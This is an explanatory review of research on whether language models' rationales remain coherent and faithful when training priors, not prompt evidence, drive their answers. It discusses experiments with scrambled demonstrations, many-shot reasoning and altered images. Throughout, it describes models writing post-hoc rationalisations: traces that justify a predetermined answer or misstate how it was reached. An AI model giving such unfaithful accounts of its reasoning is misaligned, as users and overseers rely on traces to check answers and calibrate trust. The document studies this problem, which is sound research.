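# Do language models' rationales stay coherent when prior beliefs drive the answer?

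## What makes a rationale coherent, and what makes it faithful

A rationale is any text that a language model offers as the reason for its answer. It may come after the answer, when a user asks for an explanation, or before it, as step-by-step working called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. People read rationales to check answers and to judge how far to trust a system. Researchers also rely on them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and estimates that in 21.7% of them a method or safety claim depends on the trace being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

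That reliance is risky, because a model can write a fluent rationale for an answer that depends more on its training than on the evidence in its prompt. Chochlakis and colleagues found in 2024 that human raters still judged rationales reasonable after the researchers had scrambled the examples in the prompt. A rationale's steps can follow from one another even if its premises are false, and it can persuade a reader without describing anything that happened inside the model.

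### How a model writes a trace and an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, the early tokens form the trace and the last few form the answer. With Q for the question, R for the trace and A for the answer, the probability of getting a particular trace and answer is

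P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The first factor is the probability of the trace R given the question Q, which *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes as a product with one term per token. The second is the probability of the answer given both Q and R. Much of the trouble with rationales starts because the answer can depend on Q directly as well as on R. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, point out that each token can depend on any of the tokens before it. In one of their examples, a model adds 625126 and 542611 digit by digit and ends with 1167737. It may have assembled that total from the digits in the trace or computed it afresh from the two numbers in the question, and the text would be the same in either case.

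Prompts often also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples that show the model the task. A demonstration for a sorting task might be a customer's message followed by the right category. Demonstrations come before the trace and the answer, so they can influence both.

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before they answer, but users of the commercial ones often cannot read that trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model summarises it, and many models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, likewise says that developers can request a summary but cannot see the raw tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought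 summaries" of the model's raw thoughts. Someone who finds such a summary coherent is judging the summariser's prose along with the trace, and the summariser could well obscure a contradiction.

### Prior and posterior

In statistics, a prior is how probable one considers something before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is how probable one considers it afterwards. For language models, researchers use "prior" to mean the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers from training alone, and "posterior" to mean the probabilities it gives once the prompt has supplied evidence. The terms apply only loosely, because a model isn't guaranteed to combine prior and evidence as the rules of probability require.

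Suppose a model has to label online comments with an emotion. Its prompt contains three demonstrations, all sarcastic complaints such as "Lovely, the train is late again" labeled "annoyance", followed by a new comment, "Great, another Monday". Without informative demonstrations, the model would give "joy" a probability of 80% and "annoyance" 10%. With the three demonstrations, it gives them 75% and 15%, so the demonstrations barely change its prediction. The model answers "joy" and reasons that the writer opens with "great", a word of approval, that people who approve of an event are happy about it, and that the comment therefore expresses joy.

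That answer is prior-driven, meaning that the prior mainly fixes it and the evidence in the prompt changes little. In practice nobody can look up a model's prior, so researchers estimate it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put a multiple-choice question to a model, allow it no trace, and take the probabilities of its direct answers as a stand-in for its belief. They measure the strength of the belief by normalised entropy, which for n answer choices is

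H = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

A low H means the model has a strong belief. H is 1 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the choices and 0 when it puts all of it on one choice. With two choices, a split of 99% to 1% gives an H of about 0.08.

This is a belief about a single question that the model has already read. For the Monday comment, a direct answer would reflect both the comment's wording and the model's general tendencies with emotion labels. The task prior is the model's broader tendency, from training alone, to favor certain answers across a whole task. Researchers estimate it by prompting the model with uninformative or scrambled demonstrations. The two estimates can differ, so findings from a study that uses one may not apply to the other.

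### Correctness, coherence, plausibility and faithfulness

An answer is correct if it matches the right label. "Joy" is incorrect here because the comment is a complaint. A correct answer can follow a faulty rationale. Barez and colleagues describe a model that, while working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16 and a few lines later uses the right value, 13, without comment. Its answer is correct, but a reader who followed the written steps would have reached a different number.

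Coherence is a property of the text. A rationale is coherent when its steps fit together and the answer follows from them. The Monday rationale is coherent because if "great" signals approval, and approval signals happiness, then the label should be "joy". One premise is false here, since the writer does not approve of Monday, but steps can fit together even when a premise is false. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of how researchers grade traces, similarly lists coherence as one criterion alongside groundedness, validity and utility, and notes that a single step can fail several of them at once.

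The steps of a rationale are easiest to judge when a machine can check them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks of whether a trace is sound reasoning, such as redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an agent's tool calls. For tasks like identifying the emotion in a comment, no proof checker exists, so a person or another model has to read the rationale and judge it. That reader can easily start judging whether the conclusion sounds right instead of whether the steps fit together.

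Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a reader. The Monday rationale might convince someone who is skimming or who learned English from textbooks, but a reader who hears the sarcasm will reject it at once. Plausibility depends on the audience, so measuring it means asking people.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, define a plausible explanation as one that is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". This definition makes coherence part of plausibility, but the Monday comment is a reason to keep them apart, because its rationale is internally coherent and still conflicts with how most people would take the remark. Agarwal and colleagues contrast plausible explanations, which seem logical to people, with faithful ones, which are accurate about the model. They attribute plausibility to training. Models learn from a huge range of human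 writing, and developers then tune them on human feedback, so they produce the kind of reasoning people expect. Demand for user-friendly products also favors plausibility, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that this may make explanations less accurate about the model. The danger to users is better established, since they cite earlier research in which people relied too much on wrong explanations.

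The usual definition of faithfulness, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They wrote before chain of thought became common and had other kinds of explanation in mind, such as heat maps that mark the important words in a text. Later researchers applied the definition to rationales.

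Jacovi and Goldberg propose several rules for evaluating whether an explanation is faithful. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. The evaluation should not depend on correct labels, because a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful does not show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that explains a model's output by highlighting random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached any output. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

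Even a careful reading of the Monday rationale can't establish whether it is faithful. The word "great" may have led the model to answer "joy", in which case the rationale is accurate on the main point but wrong about the comment. Or the model might have answered "joy" to almost any short comment without a swear word, regardless of "great". One could change the comment and see whether the answer changes, but Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests show only whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. They consider this consistency necessary for faithfulness but not proof of it, because the answer and explanation may still come from different computations inside the model, perhaps from different parameters.

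The definition also leaves something vague, as Jacovi and Goldberg themselves say: what is the "reasoning process" of a model? Barez and colleagues answer in terms of causes. They ask for four things:

- Causal relevance: each step matters, so that replacing a step with its negation would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer results from the reasoning, and no unmentioned factor stands in for it.
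- Completeness: the rationale discloses every critical cause of the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps meet normal standards of correct reasoning.

Barez and colleagues call the four criteria in this list jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. The second statement is more consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. If a model really did mistake sarcasm for delight, a faithful rationale has to report the mistake.

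### Three routes from a prior to an answer

A prior can do its work at more than one point. Wan and colleagues add the model's belief, B, to the formula for trace and answer:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

B appears in both factors, so it may affect the trace, the answer or both. A prior could therefore have led the model from "Great, another Monday" to "joy" in at least three ways.

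The prior shapes the trace, which then produces the answer. The model has learned in training to associate "great" with approval, so it writes that the writer approves of the event. That sentence then makes "joy" the most likely label.

(b) The prior fixes the answer, and the model writes the trace to fit. By the time the model has processed the comment, its internal state already holds "joy", which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a "pre-committed answer". The trace mentions "great" because it is the only word in the comment that supports the label.

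(c) The prior shapes the trace and the answer separately, and neither causes the other. The model writes the sentence about approval because it links "great" with approval, and it picks the label because it generally leans towards "joy" on this task.

All three can produce the same coherent text. They differ in what would happen if something changed. Suppose a researcher replaces the trace with the sentence "The writer is being sarcastic". If the trace produces the answer, the label should move from "joy" towards "annoyance". If the answer was settled beforehand, or came from the prior separately, the label stays "joy". To tell those two cases apart, the researcher has to intervene on the model's internal state. If the settled answer is switched from "joy" to "annoyance", a trace written to fit it should change as well, perhaps to a remark about the weariness of "another Monday". If the prior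 acts on the trace and the answer separately, changing what produces the label should leave the trace's sentence about approval as it was.

Only route (b) is post-hoc rationalisation, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines as constructing steps retroactively "to rationalize a predetermined answer". The other routes have no predetermined answer. Some of the literature uses the term more widely. Bao and colleagues draw a "common cause" graph, in which the instruction influences both the trace and the answer, but the trace does not affect the answer. A follow-up paper, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), calls this kind of trace a post-hoc explanation of a latent belief. Its test measures whether changing the trace changes the answer, and the result is negative whether the model settled the answer first or the prior acted on the trace and answer separately. The separate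 route has one distinctive symptom. Because only a shared origin connects the trace and the answer, the trace may argue for one label while the model gives another. The text shows nothing unusual unless this mismatch occurs.

When the trace produces the answer, a rationale can be faithful even if the evidence barely affects it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and as unfaithful when a direct shortcut from prompt to answer bypasses the trace. The Monday rationale would meet this definition on this route, even though the three sarcastic demonstrations contributed almost nothing, because the prior had already determined what the trace would say about "great". It does less well under the completeness requirement of Barez and colleagues, because it omits the lean towards approval that decided the case.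 It seems fairest to call such a rationale an accurate but incomplete report, covering only the last part of the process.

Wan and colleagues found some evidence that a model's prior beliefs influence its reasoning trace. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on common-sense questions. When its direct answers were more confident, its traces were shorter, contained more argument for the final answer and less against the alternatives, and more often supported the answer the model had given without a trace. These are correlations, and easy questions might produce both confident direct answers and short, one-sided traces without any bias. That explanation fits less well when the direct answer was confident but wrong, and reasoning seldom corrected those answers either.

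A model's answer can draw on the prompt and the trace at once, so Fu and colleagues think language models most likely mix reasoning and explaining. The mixture varies with the task. In tests by Bao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers depended on its trace for grade-school word problems but depended little on it for long addition.

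## Experiments that scramble the examples in the prompt

A researcher can test how much a model relies on the demonstrations in its prompt by scrambling them. If the model gives nearly the same answers when the demonstrations make no sense, it was not relying much on their meaning. Chochlakis and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Southern California, used this method in two studies in 2024, one on emotion labels and one on rationales. In the study of rationales, people also rated what the models wrote, so it bears directly on whether a rationale stays coherent when a prior drives the answer. The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

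### Random labels in place of correct ones

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* to test whether the labels in demonstrations need to be correct. They gave each model 16 demonstrations, each a text with its label, and then replaced every label with one picked at random from those the task allows. A glowing film review might therefore be labelled "negative" by chance. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 26 datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, hate speech detection and question answering. They count these as 12 models because they ran each one in two ways, choosing either the label that was most probable given the text or the label that made the text most probable.

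Random labels lowered nearly every model's score by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In follow-up tests on nine of the datasets, models still did significantly better with demonstrations whose labels were all wrong than with no demonstrations.

To find out why demonstrations helped, Min and colleagues altered other parts of them. Replacing the texts with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from a text. Removing the texts or the labels altogether brought performance to about the level reached without demonstrations, or below it. The demonstrations seem to have helped by showing the kind of text, the available labels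 and the format of an answer. The model's knowledge of which label fits a text came from its training, where the word "positive" had already appeared alongside praise.

Min and colleagues say that the models did not learn the task from the demonstrations if learning means picking up the link between texts and labels, but did if it includes adapting to the format and the range of labels.

There are some large exceptions to these averages. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues (2022) replied that the importance of correct labels varies with the experimental set-up, especially the wordiness of the prompt template and the size of the model. Early work also suggested that rationales might behave differently from labels. Min and colleagues mention a study in which Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh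 put rationales into the demonstrations for tasks such as math problems. Wrong equations in a rationale hurt performance less than one might expect, but using the rationale from a different example made it significantly worse.

### Measuring the pull of the prior

Sentiment is easy to classify for a model that relies on its training, because most people agree on what a positive review is. Emotion is harder because people disagree about what a short comment expresses, one comment can have several labels, and labeling conventions differ between datasets. A model that relies on its prior will miss the conventions specific to a dataset, which it could learn only from the demonstrations in the prompt.

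Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested this on two collections of social media posts. SemEval 2018 contains tweets that annotators marked with any of 11 emotions. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions, which the researchers pooled into seven groups to make the task feasible. They tested Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 2 13B and 70B, and GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to 0, so the models always picked the most probable token and differences between runs came from the prompt rather than from chance.

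Chochlakis and colleagues tried three ways to estimate the task prior. The first asked for labels with only an instruction and no demonstrations. The second used real texts as demonstrations but gave each one the labels of another text in the dataset. Because each text's labels were moved as a set, this kept common combinations and the approximate frequency of each emotion. In the third, a coin flip decided whether each emotion applied. The second method produced the predictions closest to the correct labels and to the model's other predictions, and they used it for their main results.

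They then compared the model's ordinary predictions, made with correctly labeled demonstrations, with the stand-in for the prior and with the correct labels. One of their measures of similarity is the Jaccard score. It divides the number of labels that two sets share by the number of labels that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The difference between two such scores gives the pull of the prior:

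Pull = J(prediction, prior) − J(prediction, truth)

Suppose the comment is "They shut the library where I learned to read, and nobody from the council even came," and the correct label in the dataset is {sadness}. With scrambled demonstrations, a model predicts {anger, sadness}, which is taken as its prior. With correct demonstrations, it predicts {anger}. This prediction shares one label out of two with the prior, which gives 0.5, and none with the correct label, which gives 0. The pull is the difference, 0.5. A negative value would mean that the prediction was closer to the correct label.

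In this example, the model dropped "sadness" when given the correct demonstrations, so they did change its answer. A positive pull therefore shows only that the model ended up nearer to its prior than to the truth, not that it ignored its demonstrations. The researchers average over hundreds of comments and check the result with F1 scores, which balance the share of a model's labels that are right against the share of the right labels it finds.

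Most of the models had a positive pull, and larger models were pulled more. The pull was stronger for Llama 2 70B than for Llama 2 13B and very strong for GPT-3.5, and only smaller models showed a negative pull. On GoEmotions with 15 demonstrations, Llama 2 70B's predictions had an average Jaccard score of 0.558 with the prior and 0.291 with the correct labels. When the researchers drew a different set of 15 correctly labeled demonstrations, the new predictions matched the old ones at 0.554, so scrambling the labels changed the predictions no more than choosing other examples did. Predictions from the scrambled prompts scored 0.255 against the correct labels, which means that having correct labels in the prompt raised the score by less than 0.04. With five demonstrations, it did not raise the score at all (0.249 with correct labels, 0.250 with scrambled ones).

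The finding about model size is based on few comparisons. Llama 2 is the only family that appears in two sizes, and GPT-3.5 differs from the open models in training as well as size.

A low score against the correct labels might also mean that the labels are too erratic for any model to learn from the text. But Chochlakis and colleagues trained Demux, a much smaller system, on such datasets in the conventional way, and it outscored the language models by more than 50% on GoEmotions, so the labels do follow a pattern. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Demux learned from a whole training set and the language models from a handful of examples.

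They also labeled the demonstrations with the model's own predictions from scrambled prompts and scored the model against those predictions. GPT-3.5 scored almost twice as high as it did on the correct labels. Evidently it could handle the format and several labels at once, as long as the demonstrations matched the answers it already tended to give.

Some of models' apparent resistance to the examples in a prompt arises because the examples contradict each other. Datasets usually combine annotators' judgments by majority vote, so different people can prevail on different comments, and the resulting labels may not match any one person's way of reading. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, compared these combined labels with those of individual annotators on GoEmotions and a dataset about morality.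 With 45 demonstrations, the models predicted the combined labels less well than those of most individuals, with the combined labels ranking on average at the 22nd percentile. The researchers concluded that combining labels adds noise but does not explain the whole gap. They also found that a clear and consistent pattern in the demonstrations can shift a prior.

The stand-ins are also not priors in the statistical sense. A real prior would stay the same whichever random labels were in the prompt. In the emotion study, the stand-ins varied from run to run about as much as ordinary predictions did, and Chochlakis and colleagues accept that they are "not true Bayesian priors". The stand-ins varied less in larger models, which the researchers take as a sign that they would approach the real prior in a large enough model.

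### Scrambling the reasoning as well

The emotion study involved no rationales, and a label alone gives a model little information about why someone chose it. If the demonstrations spelled out the reasons, the model might be able to follow them. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six models: Llama 2 and Llama 3, each in a small and a 70-billion-parameter version, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

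*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* used 100 comments from GoEmotions and 100 from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, in which annotators marked comments with any of six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The code released with the paper pools the emotions in GoEmotions into broader categories. It counts "annoyance" and "disgust" as anger and, less predictably, "relief" and "realization" as admiration. A model could hardly guess the second grouping from the word "admiration", so it would have to learn it from the demonstrations.

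Each demonstration had a text x, a piece of reasoning r and a set of labels y. Two experts wrote the reasoning, working independently from a single example, and the main experiments used one expert's version. A sound demonstration might pair "Lovely, the train is late again" with the reasoning "The writer calls a delay lovely, which is sarcastic and shows irritation" and the label "anger". In an ordinary prompt the three parts belong together, and the researchers write this as p(x, y, r), meaning that they draw them jointly from the dataset. They had three ways of breaking the parts up:

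- p(x, r) p(y): the text keeps its own reasoning, but the labels come from another example. The explanation of the sarcasm about the train now ends in "optimism".
- p(x, y) p(r): the text keeps its own labels, but the reasoning comes from another example. The train comment is now followed by an account of someone's grief for a dog, and then by "anger".
- p(x) p(y) p(r): all three parts come from different examples. The train comment is followed by the grief for the dog, and then by "optimism".

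They use the full scramble, p(x) p(y) p(r), as a stand-in for the task prior when a model has to reason before it answers, and call it a reasoning prior. The partial scrambles help show whether the labels or the reasoning made the difference.

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers, so if scrambling the reasoning changes the predictions, the cause may be the new wording and not the lost meaning. As a consistency check, Chochlakis and colleagues also gave the models the same texts and labels with the second expert's reasoning, which was just as valid but worded differently. The difference between the predictions made with each expert's reasoning shows how much change to expect from wording alone. If scrambling changes the predictions no more than that, there is no sign that the models used the meaning that scrambling destroyed.

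When only the labels were randomised, the predictions stayed about as close to the ordinary ones as they did with the second expert's reasoning, across the models. Randomising the reasoning moved the less capable models' predictions away from those they gave with sound reasoning, so the content of the experts' reasoning mattered to some extent. It made much less difference in Llama 3 and the GPT models. Their ordinary predictions were notably closer to those from the full scramble than to the correct labels. Even the predictions from scrambled prompts with no reasoning were closer to the ordinary ones than the correct labels were.

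The accuracy results are consistent with this. On morality, demonstrations with reasoning did no better than demonstrations with labels alone. On emotion, they greatly improved the smallest model's accuracy but hardly changed that of the best models. Chochlakis and colleagues do not think the larger models had memorised these public datasets and so didn't need the examples, because a model that had memorised the labels should have scored higher.

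The result for the larger models seems to conflict with Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's finding that random rationales hurt performance. The tasks may explain the difference. A math problem often needs several steps, and a demonstration can show what kind of steps to take. A model can label the mood of a one-line comment without any steps, so an irrelevant paragraph in the demonstrations has less to disrupt. Neither study tested this explanation.

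### What the raters saw

The same two experts then judged rationales written by the models on two criteria. The reasoning had to be relevant to the comment and describe it plausibly, and the labels had to be derivable directly from the reasoning, whatever the comment said. A rationale did not have to be correct to meet these criteria. Chochlakis and colleagues report that the models routinely missed sarcasm, which they give as an example of an error that can leave the reasoning coherent and relevant. A rationale that reads "Great, another Monday" as approval and concludes "joy" could therefore meet both criteria.

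The question about the reasoning mostly concerns plausibility, and the question about the labels covers coherence only as it relates to the answer. Neither specifically tests whether the steps within the reasoning fit together. The full results are below.

| Model | Demonstrations | Dataset | Reasoning is relevant and plausible | Labels follow from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sound | Morality | 99% | 87% |
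| GPT-4o | Sound | Emotion | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | Sound | Morality | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | Sound | Emotion | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | Scrambled | Morality | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Scrambled | Emotion | 89% | 94% |

"GPT-4o" in these results probably means GPT-4o mini, the smaller version and the only one mentioned in the study's methods. A later paper by Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Humans Hallucinate Too*, lists "GPT-4o (gpt-4o-mini)" among its models. The ratings don't cover Llama 3 70B with scrambled demonstrations, so all their evidence about prior-driven rationales comes from one model.

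The scrambled rows matter most here. When the demonstrations are sound, we can't tell whether a given rationale accompanies a prior-driven answer, because the pull is an average over all the comments and the researchers did not separately rate the cases where the prior prevailed. After the full scramble, the demonstrations give no valid information about which labels suit which comments, so any sensible connection the model makes between the new comment and a label must come from its training.

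Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that such rationales "remain reasonable and coherent despite the noise". Their ratings support this on the emotion dataset. Scrambling lowered the share of reasoning rated relevant and plausible from 95% to 89%, and raised the share of labels that followed from the reasoning from 92% to 94%. If the experts rated all 100 comments, these differences could easily be due to chance. On the morality dataset, the first measure fell from 99% to 81% and the second from 87% to 48%. The 39-point fall is far too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 100. Chochlakis and colleagues mention this exception in their discussion but leave it out of their conclusion. It would be more accurate to say that the reasoning mostly remained plausible on both datasets, but the labels usually followed from it only on the emotion dataset.

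### Why the labels stopped following

The scrambled demonstrations may themselves have taught the model to give labels that don't follow from its reasoning. Each one shows reasoning followed by unrelated labels, so a model that imitates them closely would write sensible reasoning about the new comment and then attach labels that don't fit it. In that case, the 48% would be partly a product of the experiment, and weaker evidence of how the model reasons when its prior drives the answer. This is an inference that Chochlakis and colleagues neither propose nor test.

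Their partial scrambles could not settle the matter either, even with ratings, because all three scrambles separate the reasoning from the labels. The missing version is p(x) p(y, r), which keeps each piece of reasoning with its label but pairs them with the wrong text. For example, the comment about the train would be followed by the reasoning about grief for the dog and the label "sadness". These demonstrations still wouldn't teach the model how to read a comment, but each label would follow from its reasoning. If the morality score recovered from 48% to near 87%, imitation of the demonstrations would be the likely cause. If it stayed low, the model's own reasoning about morality would be only loosely tied to its labels.

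Imitation can't fully explain the result, since the same scramble did no damage on the emotion task. Emotion labels may be closer to ordinary language than morality labels are. Someone explaining a comment's emotion will often use the word "angry" or "sad", so the label nearly repeats the explanation. Few people would use "proportionality" or "purity" to explain why a comment is a moral complaint, so a model has a weaker habit of matching these labels to explanations, and mismatched examples could more easily override it. Labels are also sparse in the morality dataset, and a model that learned this pattern from the demonstrations might describe a moral complaint and then give no label. Both explanations are speculative, and a breakdown of the failed cases would help to decide between them.

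Some of the plausibility that raters saw in the scrambled condition may come from the model imitating the experts' prose and not from its training. Even the scrambled prompts contained up to 15 passages of expert reasoning. The passages were about the wrong comments, but they still showed the style, length and focus of a careful explanation. Min and colleagues had found that models benefit from this kind of information about form even when the pairing of texts and labels is uninformative.

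The choice of raters adds to this concern, because the model had just read reasoning written by one of the two experts, which may have inclined them to find the style of its rationales reasonable. Chochlakis and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed, or whether they knew which rationales came from scrambled prompts. Careful readers can differ on a question like "Is this plausible?", so without an agreement figure it is unclear whether 81% and 89% reflect a shared standard or two people's separate habits. The fall to 48% is harder to attribute to lenient raters, because leniency would have raised the figure.

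The ratings also don't show whether any of these rationales was faithful. Scrambling changes the examples in the prompt but doesn't edit the reasoning the model then writes, so it can't show whether the answer depended on that reasoning. The title's claim that larger models "don't care how you think" applies to the experts' reasoning in the prompt. A model could ignore all of that and still derive every label from its own reasoning.

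One would expect the mismatches on morality if the prior acted on the trace and the answer separately, but a model that merely copied the mismatched demonstrations would produce the same text. Chochlakis and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their results cannot distinguish among the three routes by which a prior could lead to an answer.

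## Whether more examples or more reasoning loosen the prior

Chochlakis and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 45 demonstrations per prompt. Newer models can take in a hundred or more, and many write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Both changes could weaken a prior, since more demonstrations supply more evidence about the task and a trace gives the model a chance to work through that evidence.

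In recent experiments, examples overrode models' priors most clearly when all the examples followed one simple rule. More reasoning helped less reliably, especially on tasks where people disagree about the right answer.

### The earlier dispute over flipped labels

Min and colleagues had found that random labels in the demonstrations did little harm. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels instead, so that a positive review in the prompt was labeled "negative". Large models followed the reversal, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models do learn from the labels in demonstrations but struggle to fully overcome their preferences from training. Wei and colleagues'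 result seems to conflict with Chochlakis and colleagues' later finding that the prior pulls more strongly on larger models. But a reversal can be stated in one sentence, whereas a model has to infer an emotion dataset's conventions from many small cases, so a large model could follow the reversal and still miss the conventions.

### Noisy examples and longer prompts

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters using demonstrations that included reasoning. The tasks were grade-school word problems, questions about dates, and coin-flip puzzles, in which the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone. Some faulty demonstrations had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, which the researchers created by reversing "yes" and "no" in the coin puzzles and inserting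 random numbers or dates in the other tasks. Others had a correct answer but errors in the reasoning, such as swapped plus and minus signs.

Faults in the demonstrations hardly mattered when there were four or five demonstrations, but mattered a great deal when there were 40. On word problems and dates, both wrong answers and wrong reasoning cut accuracy by about half. On the coin puzzles, wrong answers led the model to reverse its own answers, even at 8 billion parameters, which earlier work had suggested was too small for a model to learn to do this. Wrong reasoning did little damage on these puzzles, where only two answers are possible.

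Yang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make a model rely less on its training and more on its prompt. The coin puzzles are the best evidence for this, because their reversed answers follow a rule that the model can adopt. The random numbers in the word problems have no such rule, so the drop in accuracy there shows that bad examples disrupt a model, not that it learned something new from them.

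Overriding a prior in this way may make rationales less coherent, because every reversed coin puzzle shows sound reasoning followed by the opposite of the answer it supports. A model that copies this pattern will contradict itself. The researchers report accuracy but not how often the models' reasoning and answers disagreed.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 demonstrations. Models without training in long reasoning got steadily better at classification with more demonstrations. On math problems with worked solutions, the same models were unstable and often got worse, while reasoning models improved. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B went from 66.2% correct with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning trace became 24% shorter. It scored 65.8% with 128 demonstrations when its thinking mode was off. Thinking made no difference to its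 score on questions about detective stories.

To test whether the worked solutions mattered, or only the questions and answers, the researchers also replaced every solution with a copy of the first one. With 16 demonstrations, this did not lower scores. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. Chung and colleagues take these drops as evidence that the models learn procedures from the solutions, but the effect is modest. Even with the copied solutions, Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain from the extra demonstrations, and Qwen3-14B kept about half.

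Models also did better with solutions they had written themselves than with those supplied with the dataset or written by a stronger model, even when some of their own had wrong final answers. This advantage shrank in the more capable models that Chung and colleagues tested. Similarly, GPT-3.5 fit demonstrations more closely when Chochlakis and colleagues had labeled them with its own predictions. In both cases, the most effective demonstrations were close to what the model would have produced anyway.

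Neither of these studies estimated a task prior. For a geometry problem, it isn't clear what the prior answer would be, since a model learns methods from training as well as tendencies toward particular answers.

### Pictures that contradict the prior

A prior is easier to identify when a picture breaks a familiar pattern. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-legged peacock. Asked how many legs it has, a model answers "2", which is right for most peacocks but wrong for this picture.

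The researchers assembled 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones for five tasks, including counting an animal's legs and naming its color. Two people checked each picture without knowing the intended answer. The demonstrations mixed ordinary and altered pictures and balanced the possible answers, so a model could not score higher by repeating a common answer. If the demonstrations taught only the format of an answer, scores should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture.

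The demonstrations helped mostly on the altered pictures, where the prior was wrong. With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The paper's figures for this smaller version do not quite agree, because its reported overall gain of 9.7 points would imply a gain of about 24 on altered pictures, but with either figure the model improved more on altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

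With demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on altered leg-counting pictures rose from 4.2% to 35.8%, and Gemma-4 31B's rose from 21.3% to 70.1%. On color questions, the Qwen model improved from 70.0% to 96.7% for animals in altered colors but fell from 91.7% to 87.9% for animals in their normal colors. Demonstrations raised its overall leg-counting score by 22.1 points when the question opened with a reminder such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", and by 20.7 points without the reminder.

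Larger models were also more sensitive to the labels. On simple drawings that involve no strong prior, 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers lowered the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the smallest model's stayed at about 64%. By contrast, scrambling barely affected the larger models in the emotion and morality tests by Chochlakis and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues argue that demonstrations help a model use an ability it already has. As evidence, they report that a model given no demonstrations counted animals' legs more accurately when they blocked the parts of each picture that identified the animal. Its accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, so recognizing the species had been lowering its accuracy. Demonstrations did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no knowledge of animals could mislead them, so a few examples do not teach a model to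 count well if it can't already.

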